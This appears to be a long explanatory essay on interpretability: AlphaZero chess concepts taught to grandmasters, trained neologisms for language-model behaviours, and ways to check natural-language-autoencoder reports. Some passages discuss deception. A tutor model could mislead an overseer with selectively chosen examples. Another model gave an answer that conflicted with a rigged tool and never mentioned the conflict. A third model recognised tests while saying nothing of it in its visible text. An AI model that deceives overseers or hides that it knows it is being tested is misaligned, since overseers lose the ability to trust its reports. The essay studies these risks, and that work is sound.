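The score is positive when the directions from the human games leave a larger error. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidate vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

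The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it doesn't directly measure what grandmasters know. Suppose the garage manager services only family cars and a colleague services tractors. If both sent their recordings through the same network, representing the tractors would probably require extra directions, even though the manager knows what a tractor is. Similarly, AlphaZero may reach positions that grandmasters avoid in their own games but would understand.

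The filter can also make the opposite mistake and throw out a concept that no human has. Suppose a human game reaches a position where AlphaZero's idea would win, but neither player notices it. AlphaZero's network may still represent the idea, because the activations come from the network, not the players. The idea would then count as part of the human games, and the filter could reject it.

The players' initial results are better evidence of novelty. Before any teaching, four of the world's best grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles. Something in the positions was clearly unfamiliar to them, though it may have been a difficult combination of familiar ideas.

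### Four champions and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two of them had the same set, because Schut and colleagues wanted to try as many concepts as possible. Each concept normally had four puzzles per round:

- **Baseline:** the player looked for the best move in each puzzle.
- **Study:** the player saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's continuations.
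- **Test:** the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues randomly split the puzzles between the baseline and the test. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept, and they didn't name or describe any concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the repeats in the study round.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
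|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

Adding up the table's rows gives 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after, totals that do not appear in the paper. The fourth player's reported gain of 6 percentage points doesn't quite match the counts. Going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9 points, while going to 7 of 16 would be a gain of 6.

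If the puzzles were independent and equally difficult, luck alone would produce a difference as large as 25% against 47% about 2% to 3% of the time, so the players probably did improve. But the first grandmaster, who solved no baseline puzzles, accounts for 5 of the 11 extra solutions. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and luck would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

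The paper makes the result sound more certain than this. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. The paper's own counts don't seem to allow such a small error. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The least spread-out results that fit are five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1, and these give a standard error of

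$$\sqrt{\frac{25 - 11^2/13}{12 \times 13}} \approx 0.32$$

where 25 is the sum of the squared changes. That puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is respectable for such a small study but leaves much more room for luck.

### One concept in detail

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on a concept before being taught it, and two of four afterwards. In one of the baseline puzzles, this player moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black then drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

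White's only apparent gain is that Black's pawn now stands on h6, where it weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. Chess players who sacrifice a queen nearly always do so for an immediate attack, but here White goes on developing pieces. White stands better after the sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise have a lost position.

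In another, quite different-looking puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation it later offers the pawn on b4, near White's own king on b1. Players are taught not to open lines near their own king, but here it gives White more space when Black can't use the open lines. The grandmaster missed the queen move too, and after seeing the solution called it useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

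Schut and colleagues suggest that the plans in these two positions both use the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's pieces and prevent counterplay. That description fits many good chess plans, and they admit that the exact common element isn't clear to them. They also linked the concept vector to concepts with human names by estimating how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. The links suggest that the plan gains space and may win back material later. This roughly places the concept among familiar ones, but it wouldn't enable anyone to find the bishop move.

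The grandmaster may therefore have learned something that neither the researchers nor the player could define, as the garage manager might with the unevenness between cylinders. It is also quite possible that this player learned nothing about this concept, since someone with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two out of four about 26% of the time.

### Concepts that players did not learn

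On five of the thirteen concepts, the players did no better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and on two of these they did worse. Schut and colleagues mention that uneven puzzle difficulty and overthinking by the players, among other things, could explain this, so the result does not establish that the five concepts are beyond human understanding or much harder to learn.

But with only four puzzles before and four after, some failures are bound to occur even if every concept is equally easy to learn. The table compares the actual results with the average results expected for thirteen concepts under two simple assumptions.

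| | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Prediction if the chance of solving a puzzle rises from 25% to 50% on every concept | 8.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Prediction if it stays at 36% throughout | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The results are almost exactly what we would expect if the players had learned all thirteen concepts equally well, though a mixture of easy concepts and impossible ones could produce the same counts. The study provides evidence about the thirteen concepts as a group, but it doesn't establish whether a grandmaster could learn any particular one.

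### Other explanations for the improvement

The main weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas Schut and colleagues also trained the student networks on random positions as a control. After an hour of puzzles in which the natural move is always wrong, any strong player might start to look for strange, quiet moves and solve more puzzles without having learned a specific concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already routinely look for unobvious ideas. That is a fair point, but the baseline scores show that the grandmasters had missed many such ideas.

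A modest change to the design would be to give one player AlphaZero's solutions for concept A and another player the solutions for concept B, then test both players on both concepts. If each improved mainly on the concept they had studied, a general change of attitude couldn't explain the improvement. This comparison wasn't possible here because the players had different concepts.

Another difficulty is that the study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is a fairly good standard in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that it is much stronger than any person. But a position can have two good moves, and a player could learn to choose the one AlphaZero chooses without playing any better. It would be more informative to have an independent engine measure how much worse each answer is than the best move. The study also didn't follow the grandmasters into tournaments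 to see whether they used the ideas.

Agreement with the model would be a much worse standard for an overseer in most other fields, because they lack chess's reliable check on whether the machine's unusual choices are any good. If the garage's network made odd choices about engines, a manager who learned to make the same choices might only be learning the network's mistake.

### What the vector contributed

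The grandmasters saw positions and continuations, not the vector itself. AlphaZero could have produced these without anyone examining its activations, but the vector was used to choose which positions to show. That choice may have mattered a lot, because someone who browsed AlphaZero's games at random would see many ordinary positions and might never see two examples of the same rare plan close together. The student networks learned more from the prototypes than from random positions, which supports this.

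That comparison may be too easy, because the random positions came from AlphaZero's games in general, while the method searched for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. A fairer comparison would use positions chosen for this disagreement alone, without any vector. If players learned just as much from those, looking inside the network would have added nothing. The players also weren't told which puzzles illustrated the same concept, so any benefit from grouping the puzzles had to come without that knowledge.

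Unlike a set of positions alone, the vector lets researchers search for further examples, relate the concept to familiar ones, and check whether AlphaZero's preference in a new position fits the same pattern. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which might help them understand why it rejected a plan. The researchers had to work within a fixed amount of time because the champions had little to spare, and they think more time might lead to deeper insights.

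### Learning from superhuman play in Go

Players of the board game Go had already learned from a superhuman program without anyone extracting concepts from it. In 2016, AlphaGo, an ancestor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo estimated that only one human player in 10,000 would have made its 37th move in the second game. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It found that decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived, and that the improvement was associated with moves nobody had made before.

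The timing suggests that players improved because they had access to the programs. According to a review of this research by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains for younger players. In a natural experiment, Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

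These players may have learned concepts or just memorised good moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and an AlphaGo-like program choose the same move, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Copying can work well in the opening, where the same positions recur. The grandmaster study, however, tested players on positions they had not studied, so memorised answers would not have helped them.

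*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the programs are now everywhere in serious study, where players use them to review games. A student can propose a move, see the program's estimate of the winning chances, and try another. The student learns from the program's behaviour, without anyone translating its internal states into words. The manager might likewise learn to recognise worn belts by comparing the network's breakdown forecasts with what her mechanics find.

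Chess players also learned from AlphaZero's games long before anyone extracted vectors from it. DeepMind released ten games in December 2017 and 200 more a year later, and a book with many others came out in January 2019. Readers noticed, for example, that AlphaZero often pushes its rook's pawn all the way up the board to restrict the enemy king. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

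It is less clear that the new neural-network engines made top players better. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves by elite players with the choices of strong engines. They found fairly steady improvement over four decades and no significant effect of the new engines on the best players. The paper is not entirely consistent, since its introduction describes a marked improvement in the late 2010s. If the main finding is right, chess may differ from Go because chess players had already trained with superhuman programs for about twenty years and had less left to learn all at once. The data also stop in 2021, soon after the new engines became widely available.

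An interpretability tool for chess therefore has to teach more than players can already learn by studying the program's games and using it to analyze particular moves, which is effective and easy to do. The grandmaster study didn't compare the two approaches. Its method might teach in an afternoon what would otherwise take months, or reach ideas that ordinary study would miss, but the results don't show whether it did either or only gave the grandmasters the familiar benefit of studying with a stronger player.

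### Attempts to extend the work

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study, and outsiders would find it hard to do so exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the grandmasters' individual answers are private. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, would be a natural substitute. Other researchers are still studying strong chess networks. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks down such a network's internal states into sparse features, and cites the AlphaZero work as a case where people learned machine-specific concepts.

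Lomasov and colleagues point out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess. Their own network is rated about 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position. A network can evidently depend heavily on familiar arrangements. Chess960 puzzles would also be a demanding test for the grandmasters. A player who had grasped the idea behind AlphaZero's bishop move should sometimes recognise it in an unfamiliar setting.

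The most substantial recent work explains engines in words without looking at activations. Like Schut and colleagues, Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, compare the positions that follow a good move with those that follow a weaker one. Instead of looking for a vector, as Schut and colleagues did, they have a language model write a *motif*, a short program that returns "true" or "false" for any position. For example, a motif might check whether White has two bishops and Black has at most one.

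They then test the motif on new positions of three kinds: ones where the player kept the advantage, ones that began with the weaker move, and near misses, where the player started correctly and went wrong later. The score is the motif's lowest accuracy on any of the three. This catches explanations that fit the examples by accident. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad, but it was also true of the near misses, so it couldn't explain the advantage. The same test would be useful for Schut and colleagues' vectors.

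Language models did poorly when asked directly for an explanation. Claude Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, scored 3.1%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of motifs, keeping those more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and chose explanations from the library. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models they tested.

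Fifteen titled chess players judged pairs of explanations and preferred the ones from the library in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the overall preference could be due to chance, though it was stronger on questions where the players agreed with each other. They were asked which explanation was better, which doesn't show whether they learned anything from it, and nobody tested their play afterwards.

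Most of the motifs would also be familiar to any club player, such as being ahead in material, having both bishops, and tying the opponent's pieces down to passive defence. A few are stranger. One model's motif counts only the pieces in a central block of squares, from c3 to f6, and requires a lead of two points there. That rule is probably not in any chess book, but it is easy to understand. It also may not correspond to anything in the engine, because Press and Golubev test whether a motif fits the engine's preferences, not whether the engine uses it.

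## New words for concepts that have none

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts never learned a name for any of them. Two players who understood the idea behind the bishop move could have discussed it only by setting up positions on a board. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words, or *neologisms*, for concepts that only machines have. It also calls for new words for human concepts that machines get slightly wrong.

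Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim worry most about familiar words. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, and to stop looking for differences. They would call its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the differences are still unknown. The garage's explainer wrote "rough idle" for the unevenness between cylinders without any such marker.

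A long description could avoid the same mistake, and they accept that one may exist for any concept, but it would be cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time and could never form the word "houseboat". If the manager called the unevenness "flutter", she could ask for all the cars with flutter but a sound belt, or ask whether flutter gets worse in the cold. She couldn't do this with the label "feature 4,071" unless somebody had taught the explainer what it meant.

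### Training a word

A language model stores an embedding for every token in its vocabulary. *Neologism learning* adds one more embedding and trains only that. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

Suppose the new word is "zib" and is supposed to mean an answer of one sentence. The researchers give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate", and freeze the rest of the model. They take 700 ordinary questions and add "Give me a zib answer" to each. Every question $x$ comes with a chosen answer $y^+$, which a stronger model has written in one sentence, and a rejected answer $y^-$, which is the kind of long answer Gemma normally gives. Training then adjusts the embedding $e$ to make a loss small. In its standard form, the loss is

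$$L(e) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p_e(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_e(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ when the word has embedding $e$, and $p_0$ is the probability before training. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The first term gets smaller as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training could shrink this term just by making the rejected answer very unlikely, so the second term also rewards making the chosen answer more likely than it was before training.

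The model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word, and the word can only elicit what the frozen model can already do. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, note that trained embeddings work only for tasks not too different from those the model has already learned. This limits anyone who wants to teach the model something, but it helps an overseer, because a word that works must refer to something the model is already capable of.

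Ordinary words can also be handles of this kind. Berthon and colleagues gave several open models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt improved their accuracy more than adding a description of the rule. For XNOR, the opposite operation, neither helped. The name "XNOR" is much rarer in text, so the models had presumably learned to associate little with it. A name can therefore help a reader more than a description, but only if the reader has already learned to use it.

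### How well the words work

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven behaviours and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each word closed. For the one-sentence behaviour, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought Gemma down to about 2 sentences closed 98% of the gap. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

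They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. They tested its answers by replacing the word in the prompt with Gemma's own definition or synonym and measuring the behaviour again, a method called *plug-in evaluation*.

| Behaviour | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
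| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words control the model, but all seven behaviours already have English names, so a new word may not be needed for them. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both words together closed only 23.4% of the gap for answers suited to children.

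The definitions are more interesting for an overseer, because Gemma had learned only from examples of the behaviour and nobody had trained it to describe these words. It could still describe some of what it had learned. When asked about the word for wrong answers, its output was that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

The 83% average makes Gemma's definitions look better than they are, because a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write them. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the replies into an instruction. The questions also asked for an answer in the new style, so the replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up Gemma's frequent use of "like" and put it into the definition, though an overseer could have noticed that pattern just as easily.

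Plug-in evaluation can also pass a definition that describes the wrong thing. The examples of wrong answers came from a request for factual errors and fatal flaws, but the definition is an instruction to reply with one random word or a random string of characters. Such replies are wrong, which is probably why the definition scored 127%, but it would mislead a reader about what the word had been trained to mean.

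Gemma's synonyms for a new word also seem to reflect the embedding the word started from. The words for wrong answers and for frequent use of "like" both began as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro" for the first, and "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the second. These may describe the starting embedding more than the trained one.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found something similar in larger models. They trained a word for reckless advice about extreme sports, starting from the embedding of "thing", then prompted each of three models 90 times for a one-word definition. Qwen most often gave "imbalance", with a few answers such as "risky" and "careless". Gemma most often gave "understand" and "lied". OLMo gave "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing". Yet all three were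 at least 93% accurate at judging whether a piece of advice was an example of the word, or which of two pieces was the stronger example.

So a model may recognise a concept reliably without being able to define it. Recognition may be more useful to an overseer, who could ask the model to sort a thousand new cases by whether they show the concept, then study the two groups. But whether the model can recognise the concept depends on how it was trained on the word. In a pilot on smaller models, Africa and Holmes found that models trained on a word only through requests like "Give me a zib answer" failed a test of recognition and comparison in 11 of 12 runs, while those trained on direct questions about examples nearly always passed.

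A strange word in a definition isn't good evidence of a strange concept either. Park and colleagues' model sometimes used invented words, such as "Poornessily", to describe its new word for child-friendly answers. The concept was familiar, and the researchers suspect that the invented words were failed attempts to write the new word itself.

### Synonyms that only models understand

In an early experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of its word for one-sentence answers. Gemma wrongly replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". When they prompted it with "Give me a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, it listed the ingredients in single words, followed by "Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's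 median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

They call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they reliably produce the behaviour in models but look odd or unrelated to people. Not every unusual adjective shortens the answers, since asking for a "record" answer left Gemma at 42.8 sentences. Some words that people would expect to work don't. Gemma listed "detailed" as a synonym of its word for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter.

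"Machine-only" is a little strong for some of these. A person told to give a "lack answer" might well guess that something should be left out, and "statement" is a sensible hint for a single sentence. "Identical" is a better example, since few people would guess that asking for an identical answer roughly halves its length.

An explainer that used "lack" to mean "brief" would mislead its reader. Checking the report with a second language model might not reveal the misunderstanding, because that model could also treat the words as synonyms, as Gemini did.

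### A model that teaches its user

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it. They want new words for things just beyond what the reader already knows. They borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can do with guidance but not yet alone. Unlike a printed list of words, a conversation can adjust to each reader.

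Kim, Hewitt and colleagues develop this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In *agentic interpretability*, a model actively helps its user understand it over many turns of conversation, while keeping track of what the user knows and has misunderstood. Their hypothetical example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play, introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", and sets gradually harder puzzles. The player can ask questions along the way, which the grandmasters in the real study could not do.

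The same approach would help the garage manager. She might confuse flutter with the sound of a loose bracket, and might never learn the difference from a fixed set of fifty recordings. A tutor that detected the mistake could play her the two sounds one after the other.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could mislead its user or leave out important behaviour, so they think directly inspecting a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. In June 2025, they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this period as a chance for people to catch up.

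They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its internal states, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. The model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see and alter. This might expose some lies, but the researchers would need to know enough about those internal states to notice a contradiction, and they wouldn't know enough when the concept involved is one that nobody understands.

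A deceptive tutor wouldn't need to say anything false. Suppose that flutter predicts breakdowns only in engines that also run hot. The tutor could play the manager only recordings of hot engines, and she would pass every test it set while missing half of the concept. A tutor that knows its student well can also easily tell her what she expects to hear, as the human simulator does. The manager should at least take her final test on recordings the tutor didn't choose.

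It is also hard to measure whether such teaching works. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two people using the same tutor receive different lessons. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this makes results hard to reproduce and causes hard to isolate, and that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary that other people can check, and replacing some of the human students with language models. Language models would be cheaper than human students, but they might learn immediately from an explanation full of machine-only synonyms that would baffle a person.

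### Starting from a concept inside the model

A new word would be most valuable for a concept that people don't have, but there is very little evidence about such words. In their first paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried once to learn a word from a model. They had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train a word for Gemma's own idea of a good response. Gemma's answers scored 3.8 on average when they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for extremely *not* good ones.

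The difference is small, and since Gemma tends to give everything a 4, it is unclear whether the "extremely good" answers were better than usual by its own standard. The answers suggested that Gemma rates effusive language highly and refusals poorly, but the researchers already knew from the scores that it often rated refusals lowest. A comparison with the ordinary word "good" would have been more useful because it would have shown how Gemma's concept differs from the human one.

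The later experiments include a behaviour that is harder to describe in English. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when its prompt contained the word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead. Nobody knows exactly what makes an answer more probable under Gemini, so this word comes closer to naming a machine concept. Part of what it captures may be brevity. About 63% of the answers were short, and when the prompt also asked for plenty of numbers, only 4% were short and the success rate fell to 24%. The experiment tested whether the word worked on Gemma, but not whether people could learn what the answers had in common.

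In all these cases, researchers chose the property and then trained a word for it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose starting from a pattern inside the model instead. They separate *designation*, giving the pattern a stable identifier, from *interpretation*, saying what it stands for. Before anyone can interpret a pattern, researchers could designate it, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens.

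Pierucci and colleagues also argue that most possible properties of a model's internal states have no description at all. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, while an idealised, continuous space of activations has far more properties. The mathematics is right, but the same argument shows that most sets of whole numbers can't be described either, and people still understand arithmetic. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of these properties, and so far they have only sketched a research programme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the search for concepts outside human categories "underexplored".

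Nobody appears to have taken a concept found inside a language model, trained a word for it, and then taught the word to people, although the methods for each step exist. Researchers could pick a feature that no label fits, collect pairs of texts in which the feature is strong in one and weak in the other, and train a word on direct questions about those pairs. They could then use the model's judgements to choose examples for human students, and test the students on new texts.

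The hard part would be making the training pairs. Africa and Holmes tried to train a word for harassment from toxic replies, each paired with another model's civil rewrite. The rewrites also differed from the originals in general style, and the word's low scores suggest that it never separated toxicity from style. The researchers could suspect this because they knew what toxicity was. With an unfamiliar concept, researchers might teach people to recognise a difference in style and believe they had taught them a new concept.

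## Checking a report the overseer could not have written

The garage manager can check a report that she could have written herself, but if it describes a fault she has never heard of, she needs another way to tell whether the fault is real. Researchers have tried several such methods on natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of activations mix accurate readings with invented details.

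### The score that comes with the text

Every description from such an autoencoder comes with a score for how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. A high score does not show that the description is true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, deliberately began one autoencoder's training with implausible statements. That autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as autoencoders with a normal start, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

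Denamganaï measured what the score can distinguish, using the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's own description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The score can therefore identify the right conversation but is little help in checking a single claim. Part of the weakness may lie in the test, which counts the original description as true. If the original claim was also made up, there is no reason for either version to score higher.

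Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an autoencoder for the same model. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though the test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Dingeto also tested descriptions of small artificial models whose contents were known exactly. The autoencoders had developed false wording that their own reconstructors relied on. When a second reconstructor that had never seen the autoencoder's texts scored the descriptions, the share of these false claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Using an outside reconstructor is a useful check for private codes, but it can't catch a mistake that any reconstructor would accept.

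### Editing the text and watching the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evidence outside the score. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Then they ran both versions through the reconstructor $AR$ and added the difference to the model's real activation $h$:

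$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{mouse}}) - AR(z_{\text{rabbit}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. At 0.5 or above, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

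The added vector may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always gave an even one with it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token in the instructions and added the resulting vector at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to recur on the public version of the model.

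Šekrst and Geld point out that Opus may have responded to the vector as it would to an instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The altered state could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, and the edit would have the same effect on all three.

The test also depends more on the new text than on the old one. Suppose a description falsely claims that the user is a beginner, and researchers change "beginner" to "expert". The added vector might well make the model's replies more technical, even if the original activation contained nothing about the user's skill. In the poem, there was independent evidence for the rabbit because Opus normally ended the couplet with "rabbit". A good control would be to edit claims known to be invented. For example, one description of the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the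 prompt. If edits to invented claims changed behaviour as often as edits to accurate ones, a successful edit would be no evidence that the original claim was true.

### Comparing with a second tool

In another case, a user gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer while reading the question and later reused it.

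Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Opus read the sum, before it called the tool. The early answer and the tool's result both influenced the final answer, but the early answer did so more. The graph is good evidence for the report because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer's text.

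The graph supports only part of the report, though. The descriptions also mentioned deception at the token where Opus gave the conflicting answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Opus was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive anyone, because the earlier descriptions didn't mention deception. That interpretation is reasonable, but the graph can't confirm it because it traces arithmetic. An overseer would probably care more about the possible deception than about where the 491 came from.

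### Looking for a cause outside the model

The most satisfying check traced the Russian replies to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, one each in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language Opus switched to appeared in the descriptions well before Opus wrote a word of it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all.

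Anyone can read a training example without knowing what an activation is, so the overseer can use the faulty data as evidence without trusting the tool. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stricter test, since they could be a plausible cause without being the actual one.

It is less clear that the overseers needed the tool to think of the causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, which shares three authors with the autoencoder work, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Opus descriptions of the behaviour in four of the published cases, without the causes. These were the poem, the tool call, the Russian replies, and a maths problem on which the model kept giving a wrong answer it had memorised. Opus could guess the cause each time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess, and a guess is less useful than evidence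 that identifies the right cause. Still, these cases are better evidence that the autoencoder's reports can be correct than that they contain ideas nobody would otherwise have had.

### Predicting what the model will do

An overseer who understands why a model did something should be able to predict what would have made it act differently. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test on this principle. In one example, the model Gemma misread a short function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the same mistake once in 30 attempts.

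They showed a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some runs, the model could also use a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

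The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the claims about changes that actually altered the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the connection, and the conversation it was given already contained both the cause and the behaviour.

This test is harder for the tools than an audit of a model with a planted secret, because every cause was in the prompt, where the overseer could see it. A tool that reads internal states is more useful when the overseer can't see the cause. But researchers could check the answers in these cases, and success would have been a reason to trust the tools elsewhere.

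### Beliefs that nobody can observe

An overseer cannot look up whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower that suspicion and checked whether the reports changed too.

A grader read the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses. If any of the 50 descriptions indicated that Opus recognised a test, the whole transcript counted as aware. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in its visible text. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work counted as aware.

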